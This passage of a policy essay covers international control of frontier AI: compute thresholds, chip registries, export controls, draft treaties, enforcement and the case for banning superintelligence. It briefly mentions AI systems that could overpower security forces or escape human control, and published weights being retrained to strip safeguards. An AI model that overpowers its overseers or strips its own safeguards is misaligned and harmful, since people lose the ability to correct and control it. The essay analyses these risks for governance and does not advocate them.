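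Measurement error can also hide a lot of computing. A site with 100,000 H100-class chips provides about 230 million chip-hours in 96 days. If inspectors can account for its work only to within 5%, about 11.5 million chip-hours could go unexplained. That is enough for a training run of 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Proposals for an AI treaty differ widely on where to set the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list four with strict limits on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. By the same arithmetic, a developer could reach 10²⁴ in 96 days with 300 chips, but would need 300,000 to reach 10²⁷ in the same time. A country that wanted the lower limit would have to accept inspections of far more buildings, and inspectors could still easily overlook a cluster of 300 chips.

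*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes lowering the threshold whenever a new model matches the performance of earlier ones with less compute. Broad tests of ability would show how far to lower it. The reductions would keep the rule relevant, but each one would make violations harder to detect. Baker and colleagues conclude that states probably can't use such limits to hold back a dangerous ability forever, but could use them to make sure governments understand new abilities early and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

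### How chips differ from nuclear material

Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, considers it technically almost impossible to verify limits on AI, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). He cites the possible secrecy of the most advanced work, the huge number of users and the speed at which the technology spreads. His argument is convincing for AI in general, since nobody could inspect every computer that runs a small model, but less so for the largest training runs, which still need thousands of chips.

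Nuclear inspectors have some important advantages over inspectors of chips and data centres. Nuclear work often leaves traces that a swab can pick up long afterwards, whereas removed chips leave nothing behind. A working data centre gives off heat, but so do many other buildings. But some nuclear sites are also hard to find, such as the enrichment plant Iran built inside a mountain at Fordow, which Western governments did not expose publicly until 2009.

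Civilian and military uses are also easier to tell apart for uranium than for AI chips. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while bombs usually need about 90%, so an inspector who finds 90% enriched uranium in a power plant has reason to suspect a weapons programme. The same AI chip can be used to run a chatbot, search for new medicines or train a model that helps with cyberattacks. Inspectors therefore have to find out what the chips are being used for as well as where they are.

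The IAEA has used its 8 kg figure for plutonium for decades, but the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. Stolen plutonium stays usable for generations, but chips become outdated within a few years, which helps inspectors because a country that can't get new ones will fall behind.

The biggest difference is that a state needs more uranium or plutonium to build a second bomb, while anyone with a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about one terabyte, which would fit on a drive the size of a phone or cross a 10-gigabit-per-second internet connection in about 13 minutes. Chip inspectors might notice the training run that produced the model but would have little chance of noticing the copy.

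### Weights cannot be called back

Once weights leave a developer's control, nobody can recall them, as Biometric Update notes. The developer can delete the original download, but other people may already have copies. Anyone with a copy can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and needs far fewer chips to run it than the developer needed to train it. A fine after publication might deter other developers, but would not remove the copies already in circulation.

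Duties on weights therefore have to apply before release. A developer could be required to protect its weights against theft from training onward, and to finish pre-deployment testing before publishing them. It could first offer the model through its own servers and publish the weights only if no serious problem emerged. These duties would need to be compulsory for the most dangerous models, because if one developer published such a model, everyone could get it even if the others held back.

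In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of some models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It did not cover published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

Governments have more options when a model runs only on its developer's servers. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive required Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and its own foreign employees. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the directive as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone.

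Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the order gave no specific details of the danger. The company understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in minimising the problem, but the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders judge. Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department lifted the controls after about 18 days without having explained them.

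The directive worked within hours because Anthropic still controlled the weights. If the company had published them, the government could not have switched off the copies. But the same episode gives other countries a good reason to want published weights, since a hospital or ministry running a model on its own computers would not have lost it overnight. An international rule on weights will be much easier to accept if it also protects users from sudden, unexplained cut-offs. Anthropic supports giving governments the power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair legal process based on technical facts.

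### Today's export controls

The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates its 42 members' lists of controlled goods, but each government decides for itself whether to grant a licence. It is much looser than COCOM, the Western committee it replaced, whose members could veto each other's sales to communist countries during the Cold War. Wassenaar's members do not include China, one of the two leading AI powers, or Taiwan, the main manufacturer of advanced chips.

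US chip controls have much greater legal force. They bind American companies and cover many chips made abroad with American technology. But the US government writes the rules and can change them whenever its policy changes. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. It relented in July, and in December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia had stopped these H200 sales by December 2026.

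Congress was then preparing to tighten the controls through three bills attached to the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Chip Security Act targets smuggling, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more oversight of chip exports, and the Match Act would make US allies stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The White House added provisions to the AI Overwatch Act on Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres. Without such provisions, a developer can rent chips it could not legally import.

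Support for the bills grew because of allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, had helped to provide restricted chips to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for exported AI chips. But Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March lets the Commerce Department choose between several methods, including "periodic" inspection. Rehman, who stresses that she is not a lawyer, worries that owners could move smuggled chips before a scheduled visit. Her concern is reasonable after the Super Micro case, though the department could still require surprise visits. The bill also gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement.

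Even a perfect version would serve American policy. Other countries would have no right to see the results, and the United States would not have to let anyone inspect its own data centres.

### The case for an international registry

A shared registry would give countries information they now have to infer from company reports, satellite images and intelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which used public sources to trace the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Nobody is necessarily hiding those chips, but they would be enough for 33 clusters like the one in the example.

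This is also an argument for starting soon. Inspectors can track new chips from the factory, but they have to search for those already in use, and that number grows every month. Koopmanschap and Barten call the search for hidden chips the part of an agreement most likely to fail. They think inspectors could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-class chips if the owners weren't hiding them, but might miss hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. These estimates rely heavily on one study of satellite images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

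A registry could also make trade easier. Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how buyers use chips could replace some bans on selling to whole countries. Nvidia would gain customers, and countries that can't buy the best chips now might get them in return for inspections. Manufacturers could refuse new chips to owners who blocked an inspector. This condition would apply to data centres even in countries that never signed the agreement, provided they still needed chips from the registered factories.

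Companies fear that inspectors will use the checks to steal their weights or training methods. Counting chips reveals little about either, so a registry could start by recording who owns the chips and where they are, while engineers develop safer ways to check training. One option is confidential computing, a feature of some chips that lets a test run on secret data and reveals only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions, so companies have good reason not to trust the technology with their most valuable models yet.

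Military data centres are a harder problem. If a treaty excludes them, governments could run dangerous projects there, but including them would mean revealing possible targets to foreigners. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Weaker states might still refuse because, as Iran's experience shows, they can't count on deterring an attack.

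Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes different methods for sensitive national security sites. If inspectors could not get enough assurance about a site, its chips would have to be switched off, which few armed forces would accept. Letting each state keep a fixed number of chips outside inspection might be more acceptable, but even 3,000 H100-class chips could perform a run of nearly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. The exemption would have to be small, and states would have to accept some risk.

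Governments could also use a registry for surveillance. A government that can see how people use computers may look for political opponents as well as dangerous training runs, and one that can switch chips off remotely has even more power. Baker and colleagues would limit checks to groups of thousands of chips and require several parties to approve any enforcement through the hardware. That would protect ordinary users at first, but as dangerous training comes to need fewer chips, governments will be tempted to extend monitoring to smaller companies and universities. The treaty should require a separate decision for any extension, so that officials can't widen surveillance just by adjusting a technical threshold.

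Poorer countries may object that controls would preserve the lead of the United States and China, which already have most of the computing power. A licence or a production limit could stop some buyers from getting chips, though a registry alone would not. If the leading states wrote the licensing rules, they could easily present rules that protect their commercial advantage as safety measures. The body could reduce this risk by applying the same thresholds to every country and inspecting the leading states first. It could also guarantee that countries which pass inspection can buy chips, but this guarantee would have little effect unless it bound the governments that control the supply.

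## Stopping a dangerous project, punishing breach and rewarding membership

Inspectors who discover a dangerous training run need somebody with the authority to stop it. Governments have that authority over companies on their own territory, and the US order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026 took effect within hours. No international body has similar authority. Stopping a run is physically easy, since technicians can end the program or cut the electricity. Keeping it stopped is harder, because developers save copies of a model during training. Unless inspectors secure those copies and monitor the chips, the developer can later resume training from the last copy.

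### Two draft treaties

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would let developers keep building larger models as long as government testers found the risk acceptable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, is much stricter. It would ban large training runs, possibly for decades, to stop anyone from creating superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task.

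| | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a halt? | AI safety institutes judge that a model above a compute threshold poses an unacceptable risk | Any run above 10²⁴ FLOP; between 10²² and 10²⁴, a missing approval or worrying behaviour |
| Who decides? | The institutes, but each state has to carry out the pause | A technical body, whose decisions the United States and China can each veto |
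| How do others check? | Audits during development, reports from cloud providers, tracking of chips, inspections | Chips gathered in declared sites, inspectors, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers |
| What follows refusal? | No set penalty | Loss of AI hardware, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes |

Under the conditional treaty, the institutes would choose the compute threshold and test models at intervals during development, with access to the models' inner workings. The institutes should "be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but states would have to ensure a pause only if the institutes determine that it does. Many test results will meet neither standard, because today's tests can neither prove a model safe nor show clearly that it would cause harm.

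Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement over who should bear the burden of proof. Luca Righetti wants tests that would persuade any policymaker of the danger, such as a trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil think developers should have to supply evidence of safety, as they do in other high-risk industries. If the evidence were unclear, Righetti's approach would let training continue, while Miotti and Wasil's would stop it. The treaty needs to choose between them. Miotti and Wasil's approach would come close to a ban because, as they admit, no developer can yet explain how its models reach their conclusions.

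Institutes may get the deepest access only to models built in their own country, so American and Chinese officials would each mostly judge domestic models. The proposal has no procedure for cases where one side clears a model that the other considers dangerous.

The MIRI draft bases its rules mainly on how much computing a training run uses. Its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a little below what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, so it would ban runs of a size that several developers had already completed by 2025. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ FLOP. For new runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would hand over its code and data for review, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

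States would have 120 days to move every group of more than 16 H100-class chips into a declared site. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 such chips would take about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to perform 10²⁴. The owner of a small, uninspected group could therefore break the reporting rule fairly easily, but would have to run the chips for years to break the ban.

A serious weakness of the draft is that its executive council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, acts by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body. Each country could therefore stop the other from starting medium-sized runs by withholding approval, but it could also veto an order to pause one of its own. The same rule covers inspections of suspected secret sites and findings of a breach. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, lets an inspection go ahead unless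 three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues expect the two governments to rely on their own intelligence agencies as well, and the draft lets a single state act against a violator without the council's permission.

Limits on computing also become less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in four years' time would produce a model that takes about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today. The MIRI draft would therefore ban research into more efficient training and better AI chips, as well as teaching or publishing that research. This ban would affect far more people than the limit on training runs and, unlike that limit, would require governments to police ideas.

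OpenAI's leaders have proposed something between the two drafts. According to Nakanune.ru's *OpenAI призвала ограничить развитие "сверхразумного" ИИ* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want a ceiling on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which developers could raise only after showing that their controls work. The ceiling could possibly be measured by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has also built a system called Control Room for stopping its models in an emergency. But a ceiling needs an outside body that can refuse to raise it, or each company will decide for itself that its controls are good enough.

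### Penalties against the two strongest states

The strength of a pause order depends on what happens to a state that ignores it. Publicity is the easiest penalty to impose, and it can hurt a company that depends on customers and investors, but governments of large states can usually withstand it. In 2016 an international tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for its claim to historic rights over resources in most of the South China Sea. China had refused to take part in the case, rejected the ruling and kept the artificial islands it had built there. Publicizing a breach would still be important in AI, because a rival government would learn that it needed to respond.

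Taking away a state's vote has even less force. The United States stopped paying its dues to UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, after UNESCO admitted Palestine in 2011. It lost its vote in 2013 but did not change its policy. UNESCO arguably suffered more, because it had relied on the United States for more than a fifth of its budget. Under the MIRI draft, neither the United States nor China could lose its vote without agreeing to it.

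Denying a state new chips could slow it down, but would not stop a training run on chips it already owns. This penalty has some force against China, but would be much harder to use against the United States. China's strongest leverage is its control of rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export several of them, and shortages soon stopped production at some foreign car factories. Withholding AI models would have little effect on either country, since both make their own.

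Broad trade measures would hurt China more than the United States, because exports make up roughly a fifth of China's economy and a tenth of America's. They would also hurt the countries imposing them. Tariffs work slowly, and a government that believes it is weeks away from a decisive military advantage may well accept the losses. Trade penalties therefore suit lasting breaches, such as refusing to pass a testing law, much better than a race to finish one model.

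The Security Council could order much stronger measures, but not against a permanent member that objects. The UN Charter makes a party to a dispute abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force. Permanent members have vetoed even mild resolutions directed at them. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. Nicaragua asked the Council to call for compliance, and the United States vetoed the resolution.

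In 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or control dangerous nuclear work, and insisted that no state should be able to veto punishment for a violation. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it wanted the United States to give up its atomic bombs first and did not trust a body in which America's friends had a majority. China could raise both objections to an AI body today.

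Scher and colleagues mention a faster penalty. American and Chinese officials could put switches inside each other's large chip clusters, so that either government could permanently shut down the other's chips. Alternatively, chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep running. In theory, either method would avoid both the Security Council and slow trade measures. But each government would fear that its rival might use the switch during an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan, or that a hacker might use it first, so neither is likely to agree soon.

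The MIRI draft allows force as a last resort. Any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb AI hardware, including in states that never joined. That member would normally try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council first, and would have to explain its action publicly. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

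The legal basis for a military strike on a non-party is weak. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments deny that this covers a danger that is not yet imminent. The Charter prevails over any conflicting treaty, so members of an AI agreement could not make an unlawful strike on a non-party lawful by consenting to it among themselves. The target would not have agreed to any restraint either. An air strike on a nuclear-armed state could start the kind of catastrophe the agreement was meant to prevent.

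The historical examples also show how force can disrupt inspections. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran in 2025. UN weapons inspectors left Iraq just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years, and Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed sites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such precedents show only that states can take these measures, not that the measures achieve their aim.

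### The case for a prohibition

Support for banning superintelligence has grown quickly. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition until the public strongly supports building it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and Britain that seek a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders intends to reintroduce his bill in January 2027. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, it would suspend advanced AI work until regulators had set safety requirements, and ban superintelligence permanently. Companies that violated it could be broken up, and their executives could face decades in prison.

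Some of the pressure comes from warnings inside the industry. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari demanded a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence in response to Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, writing that superintelligence was arriving.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in Persuasion for an international prohibition because national bans would leave developers elsewhere free to continue. People decide when to use existing weapons, but companies are trying to build systems that pursue goals on their own and could overpower a country's security forces. Engineers train these systems on enormous amounts of data and cannot explain most of what happens inside them. Even if one developer learned to control its superintelligence, a competitor could release another that nobody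 controlled.

This last point is the best argument for compulsion. If ten developers each had a 90% chance of keeping a voluntary promise, and they decided independently, the chance that all ten kept it would be only about 35%. When one failure could be fatal, 90% compliance is not nearly good enough. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

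They also argue that governments have to act before a dangerous model exists. A limit on training applies to a fairly small number of large data centres, but after training, governments would also have to control every group of chips able to run a copy. Because nobody can reliably predict how large a training run will produce a dangerous ability, they would set the limit well below the level they expect to be dangerous.

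Miotti thinks this is feasible because advanced AI depends on a few suppliers and on data centres that satellites can see. Members could use export controls and sanctions to deter outsiders. He also thinks no government would benefit from a technology that could overpower it, which would make the ban easier to keep than most arms agreements. He expects the opportunity to disappear, possibly within a few years, as chips and methods improve. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), he urges governments not to wait for another warning.

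His comparison with nuclear weapons is less convincing. He points out that nobody has used one in a conflict since 1945, despite great-power rivalry. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not exist for the first 25 of those years, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on to build tens of thousands of warheads. They agreed that other countries should not have the bomb, whereas a ban on superintelligence would require the two leading states to give up something they might otherwise be the first to get. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers did ban a weapon before armies used it widely, but states gave up little of military value by agreeing to it, and it does not forbid development.

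### The case against it, with replies

A prohibition could cover work that is not dangerous. The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether a system meets that definition, so the draft treats any unauthorised work above its limits as an attempt to create superintelligence. This would include a university that exceeded the limits because it miscounted its operations. An earlier draft by Miotti and Wasil, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), sets rules starting at 10²¹ FLOP, according to Scholefield and colleagues. A single H100-class chip could perform that many operations in about a month.

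Scher and colleagues reply that uncertainty is a reason for caution, and their technical body could exempt safe work such as medical tools or self-driving cars. This would correct many mistakes about research, but it is a weaker answer when the penalty is force. The United States justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq by claiming, wrongly, that the country had stocks of chemical and biological weapons. Evidence about a secret AI project would often be even less clear, because an ordinary data centre and a forbidden one can look identical.

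Critics also have good reason to worry about the power that enforcement would create. Under the MIRI draft, governments would track chips, interview researchers and monitor where they worked, and two countries would decide what everybody else could study. An authoritarian government could use the same system against its opponents. Scher and colleagues accept some risk here, but consider it smaller than the risk of letting a company build superintelligence, which might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. They may be right if superintelligence is close and controllable, but that would not show that a ban is safer than a narrower system such as the conditional treaty, which would monitor large developers without policing most research.

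Secret projects are another danger, because a ban would stop only the developers who obey the law. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep in touch with many of them. They also propose offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A large project would be hard to hide from these researchers. But Scher and colleagues concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. They also recognise that leaders who suspected a secret project might abandon the agreement and race to build superintelligence first.

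The last objection is that a long halt would delay cures and other benefits. People could still use existing models, but they would miss whatever better general models might have brought. If, for example, advanced AI would save two million lives a year, a ban that delayed it by 20 years would mean 40 million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, the ban would still save lives overall if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than half a percentage point. Scher and colleagues start from a risk of around 10%, so for them even a moderately effective ban would be worth the delay. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand would reach the opposite conclusion.

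The calculation also assumes that the ban lowers the risk. If it moved research from companies with outside testers into secret military laboratories, the ban could raise the risk. Opponents' doubts about whether governments could enforce a ban fairly and detect cheating are therefore much harder to answer than their argument about lost benefits.

### The nuclear bargain

Penalties give states a reason to obey an agreement, but also a reason not to join one. Nuclear agreements have also offered members benefits. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an international agency to help countries use nuclear energy peacefully, which became the IAEA in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later made such help part of what states receive for accepting inspections. It recognises members' right to peaceful nuclear energy, and members that are able to help promise to share equipment and knowledge. The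 nuclear powers also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but many other states complain that they have not kept that promise.

Through the IAEA, poorer countries get radiotherapy equipment, training and ways of controlling insects that damage crops. For many of them, this help is more useful than a nuclear power station. It is less clear that it persuades a determined government to obey. In 2007 the IAEA's Board cut 22 of its 55 aid projects with Iran, but Iran went on enriching uranium.

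Sharing nuclear technology has also helped spread the ability to build weapons. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes have rarely built weapons, partly because a civilian programme attracts attention and gives a country more to lose from sanctions. Both can be right, since assistance may make a state more able to build a weapon while making any attempt easier to detect.

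### What an AI body could offer

Ho and colleagues suggest a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would develop advanced AI or buy access to it for countries that lack it. They compare it with Gavi, which pays for vaccines in poor countries, and with the fuel bank the IAEA keeps in Kazakhstan. The bank stores low-enriched uranium for members whose normal supply fails, so that they have less reason to build their own enrichment plants.

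They expect two main difficulties. The most useful general models are also the most open to misuse, so the Collaborative might have to withhold the models its members most wanted. Access alone also does little for a country without reliable electricity, internet connections and trained people. They consider it speculative that access would persuade states to accept other AI rules.

How much danger the Collaborative would spread depends on what it shared.

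| Reward | Main danger | Could the body take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Finished services, such as medical software | Small, if the service does only one job | Yes |
| Use of a frontier model on its developer's servers | Harmful requests, which the developer can watch for | Yes |
| Chips in an inspected data centre | Secret training | Partly, by refusing replacements |
| A copy of the model weights | Removal of safeguards and further copying | No |

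The Collaborative should therefore share services widely but keep the weights of the most dangerous models to itself. Continuing services also give members a better reason to comply. Suppose a country would gain 10 by breaking a rule, and has a 50% chance of being caught and losing 12. Its expected loss is 6, which is less than it would gain. If being caught also ended services worth another 10, the expected loss would rise to 11, which is more than it would gain. A copy of the weights would not add to the loss, because the country could keep it.

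But after Anthropic's foreign users suddenly lost access in June 2026, a government may prefer a weaker model that it can run itself. To compete, the Collaborative would have to guarantee access to every country that followed the rules, host its models in several countries, and require an independent ruling before cutting any country off. The guarantee would have to legally bind the United States and China, because they could otherwise withdraw access at will.

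The two leading states do not need the Collaborative's models, but an agreement could reassure each of them about the other. Scholefield and colleagues report that sharing access could also appeal to a leading country by increasing its share of the world market. They consider trade and shared benefits more promising incentives than a joint research project. Under the MIRI draft, membership would itself be the reward because only members could own or run large groups of AI chips, though to a country outside this would look much more like a threat.

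### Promoting and policing

A body that hands out AI may become reluctant to restrict it. The United States had this problem with nuclear power from 1954, when the Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage a private nuclear industry and regulate its safety. Critics said that it favoured growth, and in hearings that began in 1972 some government experts questioned whether reactors' emergency cooling systems would work. Congress abolished the Commission in 1974. From January 1975 a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission handled safety, while a separate agency took over research and development.

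After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, a presidential inquiry found that, even after the split, the old enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power still influenced some of the new regulator's work. This is unsurprising, since many of its staff had moved over from the old agency. Japan kept its regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until after the Fukushima disaster of 2011, and then made it independent.

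A regulator with no duty to promote a technology can instead be too cautious, because people will blame it for an accident but seldom for a useful reactor that nobody built. In 2024 the US Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. An AI regulator that could halt projects would likewise be tempted to refuse whenever it was in doubt.

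The IAEA still does both jobs. Its statute requires it to increase the contribution of atomic energy to "peace, health and prosperity" and to make sure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes. The conflict is milder than it was in the Atomic Energy Commission, because the IAEA does not license reactors and different departments handle aid and inspections, but it still causes trouble. In 2008 the Board approved help for Syria to study building a nuclear power station, over American objections, while inspectors were investigating whether Syria had secretly built a reactor.

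One political reason to keep inspection and aid in the same body is that many developing countries value the IAEA mainly for its aid, and would have much less interest in an agency that only inspected them. The same would be true of an AI body, since most countries have no frontier developers to inspect and would join mainly for access to AI.

Ho and colleagues would have the Collaborative provide access to AI models and a separate organisation do the monitoring. This is the safer arrangement for AI, because a director whose aid programme depended on a company's latest model would find it hard to order that company to stop. The two organisations could still share a treaty, so that countries joined both at once. The inspectors, who would have no budget for distributing models, would decide whether a member was complying. If they found a serious breach, the Collaborative would have to suspend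 services to that member and could not overrule the finding.

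## How rival proposals divide the functions, and who would join

Governments have so far asked for much less than the two draft treaties would require. The Carolina Principles are the only one of five rival proposals from 2026 that both the United States and China have clearly endorsed, and they would leave regulation to national governments.

### Five proposals

Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September. Its signatories ask companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region can get expert help. They ask UN member states only to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together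 when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The tests would be mandatory only if a law required them, and the signatories did not say who should pass one. Most signatories govern countries without a frontier developer. A testing law in Iceland or Kenya would affect an American model only if its developer wanted to offer it there.

The text that Finland's president published on launch day had 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa, but nobody from the United States, China, Britain, France, India or Japan. By 30 October, more than 30 political leaders had endorsed the call, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

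Britain will chair the G20, the group of the largest economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when they meet in that city on 27–28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four "guardrails" for it:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
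- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham has not said whether the compact would bind anyone. He has offered other countries the help of UK AISI, which planned to publish draft international standards before the G20's December 2026 summit in Miami.

Burnham's argument for urgency rests on a letter from UK AISI. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute believes AI systems able to improve themselves without people have come much closer in recent months. The institute found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be enough for much more capable systems. It also said it was highly uncertain where the current course would lead.

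Britain will seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order makes some sense because developers can respond to a purely British law by releasing their models in Britain later. But if the talks fail in November 2027, Britain will have lost a year and still have no law.

Canada has the most definite plan for a new institution. In September its AI minister, Evan Solomon, described a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release to check that they work as intended, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. On 3 December, days after an apparent AI-enabled attack on Canadian government systems, Solomon said Canada wanted to set something up "very quickly". He did not directly answer when reporters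 asked whether governments had confirmed the board, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

G20 ministers adopted the American-sponsored *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) on 2 September in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The ministers aim to apply each sector's existing rules where appropriate, and to write new ones only for problems that existing law cannot adequately address. They also call on members to "preserve national sovereignty" and to keep international cooperation voluntary. The principles are non-binding, cover emerging technologies in general, and contain nothing on AI incidents or on testing frontier models for dangerous abilities.

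A Bloomberg report in Business Standard described the principles as urging countries not to create new regulatory bodies for AI. The principles contain no such request, although a government that prefers existing regulators has little reason to want a new international one.

The G20 ministers affirmed in a longer statement that consumers would decide through free competition which models best meet their needs. Consumers can judge a model's speed or accuracy, but a hospital can't easily tell whether the model it buys would help a stranger attack a different hospital. It also has little commercial reason to pay more for a model that wouldn't.

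UN Secretary-General António Guterres requested a multilateral framework on AI risk, due by about November 2027, around the time of the Manchester summit. He left states to decide its content and legal force.

In the table, "undecided" means that a proposal includes or leaves room for a function without settling whether anyone would be required to perform it.

| Function | Finland and Norway's call | Manchester Compact | Canada's stability board | Carolina Principles | Guterres's framework |
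|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment and incident reporting | Voluntary | Undecided | Undecided | Absent | Undecided |
| Standards and testing | Compulsory for companies, if governments pass the laws; voluntary for states | Undecided | Undecided | Voluntary | Undecided |
| Control of chips and model weights | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Undecided |
| Stopping a project | Absent, apart from a meeting of states | Undecided | Absent | Absent | Undecided |
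| Sharing benefits | Voluntary | Voluntary | Absent | Voluntary | Undecided |
| New international body | To be explored | None announced | Yes | None | Undecided |

None of these texts would yet bind a state to do anything. Burnham's first guardrail comes closest to a power to stop a project, but he has not said whether the people who "step in" would be the developer's own staff, a national regulator or foreign inspectors. These are very different powers, and governments that disagree completely about who should step in could still sign a compact that left the choice open.

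The vagueness also lets some governments support several proposals at once. Ministers of the G20, which includes Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye, approved the Carolina Principles less than three weeks before representatives of those four countries signed the Finnish and Norwegian call. They will have to choose between the two once somebody drafts a treaty, but for now the positions are compatible, because the principles permit "engagement in international discussions" and the call is only for states to explore an institution.

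### Reasons for resisting a compulsory body

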